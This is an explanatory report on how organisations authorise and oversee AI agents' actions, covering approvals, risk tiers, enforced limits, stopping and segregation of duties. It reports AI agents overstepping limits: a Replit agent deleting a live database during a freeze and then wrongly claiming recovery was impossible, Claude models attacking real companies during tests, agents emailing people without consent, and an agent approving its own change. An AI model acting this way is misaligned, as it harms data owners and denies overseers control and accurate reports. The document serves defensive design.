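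Even a poor reviewer can be worth the cost when the possible loss is large. Suppose a 45-second approval costs $0.75 in staff time and the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests. If a dangerous request would cause a $500,000 loss, the approval pays for itself when at least one request in about 90,000 is dangerous. For a $500 loss, the threshold rises to about one in 90. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the agent's waiting time. With an organisation's own figures, the same calculation would usually favour requiring approval to delete a customer table but not to correct a spelling mistake.

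Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who relies on the automated check for all his own coding. He goes back to approving each action when the agent's work involves other teams, such as when it reviews a colleague's code.

An approval also establishes who is responsible. If the insurer's agent deletes a table with the database manager's approval, everybody knows the decision was hers, so she has a reason to be careful. This works only if she has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. If she lacks any of these, her 600 approvals a day mainly give the insurer somebody to blame.

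Finally, an approval forces a pause, during which an alert may arrive or a colleague may ask what the change is for. Knight Capital's faulty program placed orders without waiting for approval, so the firm's losses grew while staff looked for the cause. A timed delay would give some of the same benefit without an approver, but only if somebody is watching.

### Telling whether an approval is real

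IMDA advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. One of the two measures it suggests is the override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that people reject or modify. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything.

A high approval rate may also mean that the agent seldom proposes anything bad. If six of the insurer's 600 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. The perfect reviewer's rate is higher than the 97% in Anthropic's data, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how well anyone is reviewing.

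A high approval rate doesn't show whether a change advisory board is useful. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. The FCA thought this might mean that the boards acted more like flight controllers co-ordinating traffic than like a check on quality. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that the boards at some firms had not rejected any changes. Those boards may have been useless, or engineers may have prepared more carefully because they knew a board would review their work. A high override rate is ambiguous too, since the cause could be a bad agent, badly written requests or a reviewer who misunderstands the work.

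Managers should therefore not set a target for the override rate. Reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless changes.

IMDA's other measure is response time. If a request takes 40 seconds to read and the reviewer typically approves it after three, she is not reading it. A long response time is less informative, because she may have been away from her desk. Comparing times across kinds of request helps, because a reviewer who spends four seconds on both listing a folder and deleting a table is probably not distinguishing between them. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

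The most direct measure is a seeded test, in which the organisation inserts a bad request and records whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this, since it changed only the text on the screen and approving the request could not run anything. The test requests should resemble likely mistakes, such as the right command aimed at the wrong table, and some should come late in a shift, when attention is lowest. Telling staff that tests happen, but not when, is fairer. The log must mark each test so that nobody later mistakes it for a real change.

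A handful of tests proves little about a reviewer, just as a few clean runs prove little about an agent. A reviewer who misses 10% of bad requests still has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row. At one test a week, 29 tests take more than six months, so it may be better to combine the results for a whole team. Frequent tests may also keep reviewers more alert. That would improve the control, but the results would overstate how well people review once the tests stop.

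These records would also be useful to an auditor, because a seeded test shows whether the approver can recognise a bad change, which a signature alone does not show.

### What the approver should see

A request that gives a raw database command and two buttons invites a reflexive click. A request with 40 pages of logs does too, because nobody will read them. IMDA recommends a short, clear request that states the risk. For the rewritten billing export, it might contain the following:

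| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Replace 14 lines of the billing export script in production |
| Reason | The new language column shifts the columns that the script reads by position |
| Origin | The call-centre manager's request for a language field |
| Effect | Tonight's export of 100,000 policies to billing |
| Tests | The export ran on the test copy; nobody has compared its totals with billing's |
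| Reversal | Restore the old script; if the export has already run, billing must reload its data |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today, or earlier if anyone edits the script |

The line about tests includes what nobody has checked, which is often what the approver most needs to know.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. In an example from IMDA, the agent proposes to back up a database and explains that the command will save a compressed copy in a particular folder without modifying the original. This helps an approver who cannot read the command. A privacy specialist would still want to know who can open the folder, since it will contain a complete copy of the data.

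IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The approver should therefore see the exact command beside the agent's explanation. Ordinary software, not the agent, should supply facts such as the number of records affected.

A yes or no is enough for a request to access a database, but a reviewer may do better to edit a plan than to accept or refuse all of it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the person approves or rejects. If the approver cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. Otherwise, a risky change could go through because no one was available to review it.

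### Carrying out exactly what the person approved

An approval is worth little if the agent can do something slightly different afterwards. Suppose the database manager approves the command "run cleanup.py". If the agent then edits the file, the same command may do something completely different. She needs to approve the file's contents as well as the command.

Software outside the model can ensure that the agent carries out only what the manager approved. When the manager approves a request, the software stores the command, its target and the contents of any script it will run. It can also store a cryptographic hash of these, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does. Just before execution, the software checks that everything still matches. If anything differs, it refuses the action and the agent has to ask again. If everything matches, the software should run the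 stored command itself, because a model that rewrites the command may change it, and it should accept each approval only once.

The facts behind the decision can change too, as in Bhadane and colleagues' example of an insurance claim whose estimate rose between approval and payment. Checking that the payment command exactly matched the approved one would not have caught this, because the command had not changed. The software would also have to check that the claim record was the same version the approver saw.

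Past approval of a similar action is not enough either. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already consented to. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not give the agent permission to overwrite the shared code's history.

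Tencent's CodeBuddy lets users approve some commands permanently, which saves time but can let through altered commands that no one has reviewed. For example, a developer might permanently allow a command that downloads documentation from a website, and the agent might later append a second command that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for the new version, but only if its monitoring flags it as suspicious. Requiring an exact match with the approved command would stop any altered version, but users would get more approval requests.

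Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, checks every action of its payroll agent against what a person authorised. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks and logs any action outside those terms. The director does not see each payment, so the hardware can confirm that a payment is within her limits but not that she would have approved it.

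## Choosing how each kind of action is authorised

The insurer's database manager cannot properly review 600 changes a day, but she could probably review 20. The insurer therefore has to decide which changes need her approval and how to authorise the rest. It should decide this for each kind of action rather than once for the whole agent, because a single task may involve reading a log, adding a column and deleting a table.

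### Listing and scoring the actions

A good list starts from the agent's tools and permissions, since these determine what it can do. A list of only the tasks the insurer had in mind would leave out the rewritten billing export. Each entry should describe an effect, such as "change a script that feeds billing". "Edit a file" is too broad, because it covers both the billing script and a page of help text. The list also needs entries for risky combinations, such as reading customer records and then emailing someone outside the company.

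The insurer then scores each entry. Dayos, the company whose agent handles internal IT tickets, did this for every type of ticket before the agent went live. IMDA reports that Dayos asked three questions:

1. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
2. Can anyone undo the action?
3. Could a person realistically review it at each step?

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is useful once an organisation has months of logs, but for a new agent it is mostly a guess, so it seems safer to assume that the mistake will eventually happen.

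Reversibility is easy to misjudge. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations elsewhere, as a contract or a sale does. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, an administrator can reset it again, but the impostor has still read whatever was in the account. The scorer should ask what effects would remain after somebody undid the action.

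Averaging the scores is a mistake. If 3 is the worst score on each question, deleting the customer table might get 3 for severity, 3 for reversibility and 1 for review, since a person can easily judge the request. An intricate change to an internal report might get 2, 2 and 3. Both add up to 7 and so have the same average, even though only the deletion could close the call centre.

The insurer can instead take the following rules in order and use the first that fits:

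1. If a mistake would be severe and nobody could review the action properly, prohibit it.
2. If a mistake would be severe but a person can judge the action on its own, require approval every time.
3. If many harmless steps lead up to one that matters, require approval at a checkpoint before that step.
4. If people can write out and test the steps in advance, treat the action as a pre-approved change.
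5. If the steps vary but software can cap the possible harm, give the agent bounded authorisation.
6. If mistakes are minor and easy to undo, let the agent act and review its work afterwards.

An action that fits none of these stays prohibited until somebody redesigns it. Limits can also change a score. A refund tool with no maximum could do severe damage, while one that software caps at $200 could not, so the two are separate entries. For the insurer, the result might look like this:

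| Action | Severity of a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person review it? | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change its own permissions or logs | High | The damage may stay hidden | Not reliably | Prohibition |
| Delete a production table | High | Only from a backup | Yes | Approval every time |
| Write and test code, then release it | Low until release | Usually | Yes, at release | Checkpoint |
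| Rerun a failed export with a tested script | Low | Yes | Yes, but there is little to judge | Pre-approved change |
| Refund a customer up to $200 | Low for each refund | With difficulty | Too many to review | Bounded authorisation, $5,000 a day |
| Correct a page of internal help text | Low | Yes | Not worth the time | Review afterwards |

### For and against each way of authorising

When a person approves every action, each one has a named approver, which auditors find easy to check. The Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval before any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. It adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Reviewers caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the insurer should keep the list of actions that need approval short.

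With checkpoint approval, the agent works freely up to a defined point, where a person reviews everything it has done so far. The reviewer sees the whole change and its test results together rather than in pieces. However, she may have to review several hundred edits at once, and rejecting them will not undo other actions the agent has already taken, such as copying real customer records into a test system. IMDA suggests extra checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

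A pre-approved change suits an agent only when people wrote the steps. The insurer's agent may decide to rerun last night's export with the tested script, but it may not write its own repair. The insurer then keeps most of the assurance it has with conventional automation. However, the agent still chooses when to run the script, and could run it on the wrong day or 40 times in an hour. The script therefore needs its own checks and a limit on how often it runs.

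Bounded authorisation handles large volumes best because the agent never waits for a person, but it lets through every bad action within the limits. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the insurer could lose $1.25 million to wrong refunds over 250 working days if nobody reviewed them. Somebody still has to review a sample, and the insurer has to decide when the authorisation lapses, which depends partly on changes to the agent.

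Reviewing actions afterwards causes no delay either, but it is safe only if a mistake does little harm before the reviewer finds it. The reviewer also needs the authority and time to reverse any mistakes she finds, or the insurer will accumulate known errors that nobody corrects.

Prohibition is the simplest option to enforce, since the agent lacks the permission. People then have to do the work, and a busy engineer may be tempted to lend the agent his own account. A prohibition also has to cover every way the agent could produce the same effect. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on company devices. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Nobody gave it a tool for deleting logs, but its broad write access lets it delete them.

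### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos's scores produced three tiers, which IMDA describes in some detail.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket once the person who raised it confirms the proposed answer; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
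| 10% | Production releases, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Suppose Dayos receives 1,000 tickets and an engineer needs ten minutes for each approval. The agent closes 600 tickets without an engineer and handles another 300, the middle tier, with an engineer's approval. Those 300 approvals take 50 hours. If an engineer had to approve all 900 tickets, the reviews would take 150 hours, so the tiers save 100 hours.

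In addition to the 50 hours of approvals, engineers spend 75 hours doing the 100 barred tickets themselves, assuming 45 minutes each. If the reviewer audits one automated ticket in ten, at the same ten minutes each, that adds ten hours.

A sample that size gives limited assurance. If the agent got 2% of the 600 tickets wrong, the reviewer would have about a 28% chance of seeing none of the 12 faulty ones. She would probably spot a common fault within a few audits but could easily miss a rare one. "Biweekly" may mean twice a week or every two weeks. If it means every two weeks, an error could stand for that long, and she might find it only if it was in her sample.

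Dayos says every action in its automated tier is reversible, so errors do no lasting damage. This is convincing for status enquiries but less so for access requests, because someone given access to the wrong folder may copy its contents before the mistake is reversed. The boundary between the tiers is also unclear. The agent is allowed to handle access requests but not permission changes, yet granting access normally changes a permission. One workable division would let the agent add staff to groups on a manager-approved list, but never change what a group can do.

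Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case is good evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but only weak evidence about its safety, because IMDA's account gives no error rates. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the barred actions as safeguards improve.

### A coding agent and a payroll agent

The default permissions of Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, depend on the type of tool. It can read files and list folders without asking. It needs approval to edit files, and the approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run a shell command or fetch something from the web. For outside tools, the user writes rules that allow a call, refuse it or make the agent ask. A new source of tools also goes through an additional check the first time it connects.

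These defaults are easy to understand and work before anybody has scored anything, but the type of tool is only a rough guide to risk. The defaults treat an edit to a help page the same as an edit to a billing script, and a shell command that lists files the same as one that deletes them. Reading without approval is harmless for most code but not for a file of customer records or passwords. Tencent partly deals with this by letting users and organisations set stricter levels for projects that involve production systems or sensitive data. Somebody at the insurer still has to decide which projects need those levels.

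Terminal 3's payroll agent gets its authority before it starts, from the human resources director's credential, which covers one monthly cycle. The credential specifies the employee records, the ceiling on the total transfer, the government-required contribution rates, the kinds of expense the agent may accept and the daily allowances. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, which stay inside the secure hardware, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

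The ceiling is the total of base salaries plus a margin. If salaries total $1 million and the director allows 5%, the ceiling is $1.05 million. In a month when the correct payroll is $1.01 million, the agent could overpay by $40,000 without exceeding it. A narrower margin would reduce that amount but block the payroll in a month with many legitimate expenses. The ceiling also cannot detect two payments with swapped amounts, because the total stays the same. The credential's other rules may catch some of these errors.

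The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and payroll is neither. Terminal 3 could reply that its agent sees no sensitive data and that the director approves the terms of each run. That answers much of the concern about data but is less convincing on payments, because the director does not see them individually. If the insurer copied the scheme, a checkpoint before the final transfer would take a few minutes a month and seems well worth having.

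### Six design tactics

Safin and Balta's scales of agency and autonomy help to compare the two cases. The payroll agent is at the top of the agency scale because payments are hard to undo. The autonomy scale ranks the person's role from operator to observer. Between these are the collaborator, who works back and forth with the agent; the consultant, who confirms the direction of a plan that the agent leads; and the approver, who signs off consequential actions. CodeBuddy's user is roughly an approver, while Terminal 3's director is closer to an observer once the run begins.

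Safin and Balta think that a powerful tool that acts only when an official triggers each step and an unsupervised monitor that only reads can both be acceptable, even under strict rules. An agent that files contracts from start to finish without anyone signing off would be the most valuable and the hardest to justify. They propose six tactics for moving a system along the scales.

| Tactic | What it does | How the insurer might use it |
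|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Pauses the work at a fixed step every time | Wait for the database manager before release |
| Escalation | Pauses when the agent's own assessment is that it should not continue | Ask which of two tables should hold the new field |
| Multi-agent delegation | Gives a sub-task to another agent instead of a person | Have a second agent summarise the test results |
| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes a tool | Take away the email tool |
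| Tool fencing | Restricts what a tool will accept | Let the database tool add columns but not drop them |
| Write staging | Saves a draft that takes effect only when somebody commits it | Prepare refunds as pending entries |

Delegation raises autonomy, and the other two tactics that act on autonomy lower it. Fencing and staging reduce agency, while provisioning can raise or lower it. Write staging is particularly useful because it makes an irreversible action reversible for a while. If the insurer holds refunds as pending until 5 p.m., staff can cancel a wrong one at no cost. But the draft must be separate from the live record, and the agent must not be able to commit the draft.

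The Australian Signals Directorate advises that an agent should not decide when it needs approval, but it also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The two recommendations are compatible if this escalation only adds pauses to those the organisation already requires. Relying on escalation alone for severe actions is a mistake, because an agent that is wrong but confident will not escalate.

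In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a system moved from one tactic to another. A public body used agents to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. At first, a specialist had to approve every dispatch. As the classification software became more accurate, the designers removed that checkpoint and sent a specialist only the documents classified with low confidence. The designers, not the agent, set the confidence threshold.

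They did not stage the emails, because they classed sending one as reversible and expected the recipient to notice a misdirected item. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible. Both can be right, depending on the recipient. A colleague who gets the wrong document can forward it, but once a customer receives someone else's medical report, the disclosure cannot be undone. The insurer should therefore score internal and external email separately.

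Safin and Balta offer a way to reason about designs but do not measure how well the tactics work. They call the list illustrative, and both of their examples come from public services.

### An experiment with a client-communications agent

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested several of these controls in a simulation of a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contact records. An agent had to send quarterly performance updates to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the version of the data used for the main results, only 14 people qualified. Under Hong Kong law, using personal data for marketing without consent is punishable by up to three years in prison.

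The experiment compared two sets of instructions, with 15 runs of each. One listed the three conditions for receiving an email. The other described the agent's role only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting, which is how Voroshilov thinks many small firms would put it. In both cases, a simulated manager sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but never gave it permission to contact anybody else.

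| Condition | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated at first, then all controls added | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper's abstract gives two breaches in 15 for the stated conditions, but that figure comes from a milder test in which the manager sent three messages. The fair comparison is between four breaches and 13. If the wording had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 400 such experiments.

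In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom (60%) had no demonstrable consent. The abstract's figure of 94% is close to the share who were ineligible for any reason.

Voroshilov then added four controls. The agent saw its purpose and conditions at every turn, the search tool returned only eligible contacts, a log recorded what the agent was authorised to do and what it did, and software checked each email before it went out. No ineligible person received an email, and the agent reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of the 15 runs.

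When the restriction on the search tool was removed, the agent retrieved ineligible contacts in 11 of 15 runs but did not try to email them. With only the log and the final check in place, it tried to contact ineligible people between two and twelve times per run, and the software refused every attempt. Those runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls, and in two of them the agent reached nobody. Enforcing a limit without explaining it to the agent can therefore waste effort and leave the job undone.

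The results do not support Voroshilov's description of each control as sufficient on its own. The log does not change what the agent does, and the published comparisons include no runs that used only the search restriction.

The experiment also exposed a problem with approving outputs one at a time. Every email was accurate and properly worded, so a compliance officer reading them would have found nothing wrong. The breach was in the list of recipients. A reviewer could detect it only by comparing that list with the people the agent was allowed to contact, which ordinary software does faster and more reliably.

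It is uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere. The experiment used one fictional firm, one task and mainly one model, DeepSeek's chat model. Voroshilov repeated the failure on GPT-4o, but in only two runs, both of which hit a step limit, and he did not test the controls on that model. He wrote the manager's messages, scored the breaches alone, and sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong. But he published the code and logs, and reported that he threw out 51 pilot runs because of faults in the simulation, some of which had made the agent look safer than it was.

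The simulation supports the claim that unstated conditions can cause this failure, but it cannot show how often real firms' agents fail this way or whether newer models would. Fifteen clean runs are also modest evidence on their own, since a control that failed in 18% of runs would still produce them about 5% of the time. The evidence for the final check does not rest on the runs alone, because anyone can read its code and confirm that it blocks emails to contacts without recorded consent. The check still depends on accurate records, and even with no pressure from the manager, one to five recipients per run had duplicate records that conflicted on whether they qualified.

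### Instructions and system-enforced limits

In July 2025, a Replit agent that builds applications from users' descriptions deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, whose founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

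The deletion was possible because development and production shared one database that the agent could write to, and because the freeze existed only as written instructions. According to SaaStr's own account, there were eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's platform offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin had in effect prohibited all changes, but the agent's permissions had not changed.

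Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application gets its own production database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

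If the insurer declares a freeze, it should withdraw the agent's write access to production until the freeze ends. This takes an administrator a few minutes and works equally well whichever model the agent uses. A written warning works only if the agent follows it, and a better model only makes that more likely.

A system-enforced limit can fail too, if nobody checks that it is in place. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They were not told which systems were part of the exercise. In one incident, the model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

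Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, when the company saw them as closer to operational failures. By September the company also blamed the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

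The conditions were unusual, because the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it happened because the people running the tests made the common mistake of not verifying a limit they believed existed, much as Knight Capital did not check its eighth server.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state what is in and out of scope, run a monitor that can stop the exercise, and phrase boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may lead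 the model to conclude that whatever it can reach is not real.

An instruction is still worth writing even when software enforces the same limit. One of the Claude models recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because it could reach the company's systems. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Similarly, an agent may treat every table its account can open as part of its job unless its instructions define the job more narrowly.

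Fixed rules also cannot describe every kind of harm. IMDA prefers them for higher-risk actions but accepts that a model may be better at detecting harmful content, for example, because it takes many forms. A model used this way needs evidence that is independent of the model it checks. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on a claim in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. In Anthropic's tests, however, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

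This suggests that wherever a rule can express the limit, such as a table, an amount or a list of recipients, the insurer should have software enforce it and the instructions explain it. The insurer should then test the limit by having the agent's account attempt something forbidden. IMDA recommends this kind of test before deployment. The test is worth repeating after any change to the network or the permissions, since a setting that once blocked the agent may no longer do so.

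### Emergencies, stopping and rollback

Approving emergency changes after they are made is riskier with an agent than with a person, because an agent could make hundreds of changes before anyone reviews them. An agent that could declare an emergency itself could also bypass every other control. The emergency process should therefore start only when a person declares an emergency or a fixed condition is met, such as the payments service being down for five minutes.

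The best emergency actions for an agent are those that contain a problem. The insurer could pre-approve a few, such as pausing the billing export, disconnecting one server or restoring the last working version of a script. Each should be tested, limited in how often it can run, and reported to the engineer on call. Even these can do harm if somebody triggers them falsely, so the insurer should not include anything that would shut down the whole call centre. If nobody has written a repair beforehand, the agent can diagnose the fault and draft one while the engineer is waking up, but she should approve it before it runs. Any wider access she needs to give the agent should end with the emergency.

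Stopping an agent also takes preparation. IMDA suggests matching the response to the severity of the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may pause the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic failure may call for shutting the agent down and using a fallback. The stop should work outside the model, by cancelling the agent's credentials or blocking its tools, because a message telling the agent to stop is only another instruction that it might not follow.

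A stop at the wrong moment can leave a change half finished. If the insurer halts its agent after it adds the language column but before it installs the new export script, that night's export will put languages in the postcode field. The insurer can avoid this by having software apply both steps together or not at all. Where this is impossible, the insurer should mark on the list of actions which ones an operator must complete or reverse after a stop.

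The rollback plan should exist before the agent acts, and the agent should not be its only author. Lemkin nearly gave up on his data because the agent wrongly told him it was gone. Staff need their own instructions for restoring a backup, and need to have tried them. A rollback is also a change, and Knight Capital's rollback made its losses worse.

Some actions can be remedied but not undone. For example, the insurer can apologise for a mistaken email or ask a customer to return a mistaken refund. It therefore needs to catch mistakes in these actions before they take effect, through staging, a cap or an approval.

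Finally, a fallback requires people who can still do the work. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over routine tasks, and may then be unable to run a critical process by hand if an agent fails. If Dayos had to switch off its agent, 600 of every 1,000 tickets would go back to engineers who may not have handled a routine request for a year. Switching the agent off for an occasional day would show whether the engineers can still handle those tickets.

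## Keeping roles separate and recording who did what

An agent can end up requesting, approving and carrying out the same change even if nobody decided that it should. Suppose the insurer's agent watches for faults and opens a ticket for each one. An administrator gave it edit access to the ticketing system so it could keep tickets up to date, and that access also lets it tick the box that marks a change as approved. One night the billing export fails. The agent opens a ticket and writes a new script, but the deployment software blocks any change without an approved ticket. The agent ticks the box and installs the script, and the ticket looks complete to anyone who reads it the next morning.

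Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper from an accounting consultancy, lists four duties that segregation normally keeps apart: initiating a transaction, authorising it, recording it and having custody of the asset. An agent that co-ordinates other agents can hold all four unless the system's design prevents it. An access review may not reveal this. At the insurer, the review would list "ticketing: edit", which sounds harmless, so the reviewer needs to check which duties each permission lets the agent perform. Here the insurer can remove the right to approve tickets, which the agent never needed.

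People who work alone face the same problem. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data, which he later recovered with help from Amazon's support staff. Grigorev concluded that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and execute the changes. He had no colleague to approve them, but giving the agent an account that could not delete the database would have partly made up for that.

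### Agents that each pass their own review

IMDA notes that splitting the work between several agents lets an organisation set each agent's tools and permissions separately. But the agents can still combine their permissions by passing work to one another.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with an agent in each of four business systems. When the sales agent closed a deal, the accounting agent posted the revenue, the purchasing agent bought any outside services the deal required, and the personnel agent updated the sales staff's commission. The company passed every access review for nine months. Then an internal audit found 87 cases where the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal after outside costs. Each action was authorised, but no person had looked at the economics of a whole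 deal.

Acciarri and Sullivan of PwC do not name the company, and the case may be hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible because it requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which an agent may rely on another agent's faulty output because checking that output is not part of its task.

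### A change of bank details

Suppose the insurer owes $48,000 to Harbour Garage, which repairs customers' cars. A criminal breaks into the garage's email account and sends the insurer a correct invoice with a note saying the garage has changed banks. Three of the insurer's agents handle the email.

| Agent | What it does | What its access review finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Enters the invoice and asks the supplier agent to update the bank details | It cannot edit supplier records or release payments |
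| Supplier agent | Makes the update, because the request came from inside the company with a document attached | It cannot enter invoices or release payments |
| Payment agent | Matches the invoice to the repair order and releases $48,000 to the new account | It cannot enter invoices or edit supplier records |

No agent exceeded its permissions, yet together they let an outsider redirect a payment. The supplier agent treated the invoice agent's message as an approved request, although the invoice agent had only passed on what it had read. A cap on payments would not help because the insurer owes the $48,000. Someone who checked the payment against the invoice and the repair order would find that everything matched.

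A reviewer can see the gap by following the transaction rather than the agents. If she asks who could have refused each step and what evidence they had, she finds that no person or agent had any evidence that did not come from the email.

Uniqus Consultech recommends that an invoice-processing agent have no write access to supplier records. It also recommends that releasing a payment should require independent authorisation, which the agent proposing the payment cannot satisfy or alter. It warns about indirect routes to supplier records as well. The insurer's invoice agent has one because it can get bank details changed by asking the supplier agent.

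The insurer can close this gap by limiting the supplier agent to drafting the change. A clerk then calls the garage on the number that was on file before the email arrived, and applies the new details only if the garage confirms them. The payment software holds the first payment to any new account until a treasury manager, who must not be the clerk, releases it.

These checks take little time because suppliers seldom change banks. If the insurer has 3,000 suppliers and 5% change banks each year, the clerk makes 150 ten-minute calls, which take 25 hours a year. Those hours cost little compared with a single $48,000 loss.

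### Identity, ownership and delegated authority

The payment software can apply such rules only if it can distinguish between actors. If all three agents shared an account called "finance-automation", the software could not detect whether the actor that changed the bank details was also releasing the payment. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and each run needs its own number so that an investigator can tell apart 50 copies of the same agent. Uniqus Consultech also prohibits agents from sharing a person's credentials, since the log would then record the agent's actions as that person's.

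In practice, agents often get an existing account with far too much access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment in which agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access management had no procedure for limiting an account to one agent's task, so the agents ran under production accounts with much wider permissions. Access reviews, which SOC 2 auditors expect, then found permissions that no role justified. This was a control failure even though nobody had attacked the system.

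GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, gives its coding agent a separate identity. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent digitally signs every commit, so others can verify that the agent made it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the edit is correct or that anyone authorised it.

Giving an agent a separate identity also must not make it the party that everyone blames. Each agent needs a named owner who can narrow its permissions and switch it off, and it should stop if the owner leaves and nobody takes over. The owner answers for how the agent is set up, and other people answer for particular decisions. In the Harbour Garage case, the head of accounts might own the payment agent, while the clerk answers for the telephone call and the treasury manager for releasing the money. IMDA warns that responsibility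 becomes diffuse when several parties, including outside suppliers, are involved in an agent's lifecycle. It is much easier to agree who is responsible before a loss occurs.

The requester's name is also worth recording. Since June 2026, GitHub's generated release notes have credited both the developer who asked for a change and the agent that wrote it. Previously, they named only the agent. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) presents this as recognition for developers, but a later investigator can also use it to find out whom to ask about the change.

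An agent should have no more authority than the person it acts for. Otherwise, a clerk who isn't allowed to edit supplier records can ask an agent to edit them for her. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a patching agent with this flaw deleted firewall logs for someone outside the privileged IT group.

Software can enforce the rule by allowing only actions that the agent's account permits (*A*), the requester may take (*P*) and the task needs (*T*). The agent's effective authority is then *A* ∩ *P* ∩ *T*. If a clerk who may only read supplier records asks the agent about a supplier's address, the agent can read the records but not edit them, even if its account permits both.

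When one agent calls another, it has to pass on the original requester's identity. If the supplier agent receives only the invoice agent's identity, it will apply the invoice agent's authority. If it is also told that the request began with an email from outside, *P* is empty and the update fails. Scheduled work has no requester, so it has to run under the owner's standing authorisation, with its own limits and expiry date.

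### An approver who did not ask for the change

Separate identities create their own loophole. On GitHub, developers submit edits as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before the edits join the main code. If a developer asks an agent for a change, GitHub lists the agent as the author. If she then approves the pull request, the record shows two actors, though only one person has made any decision.

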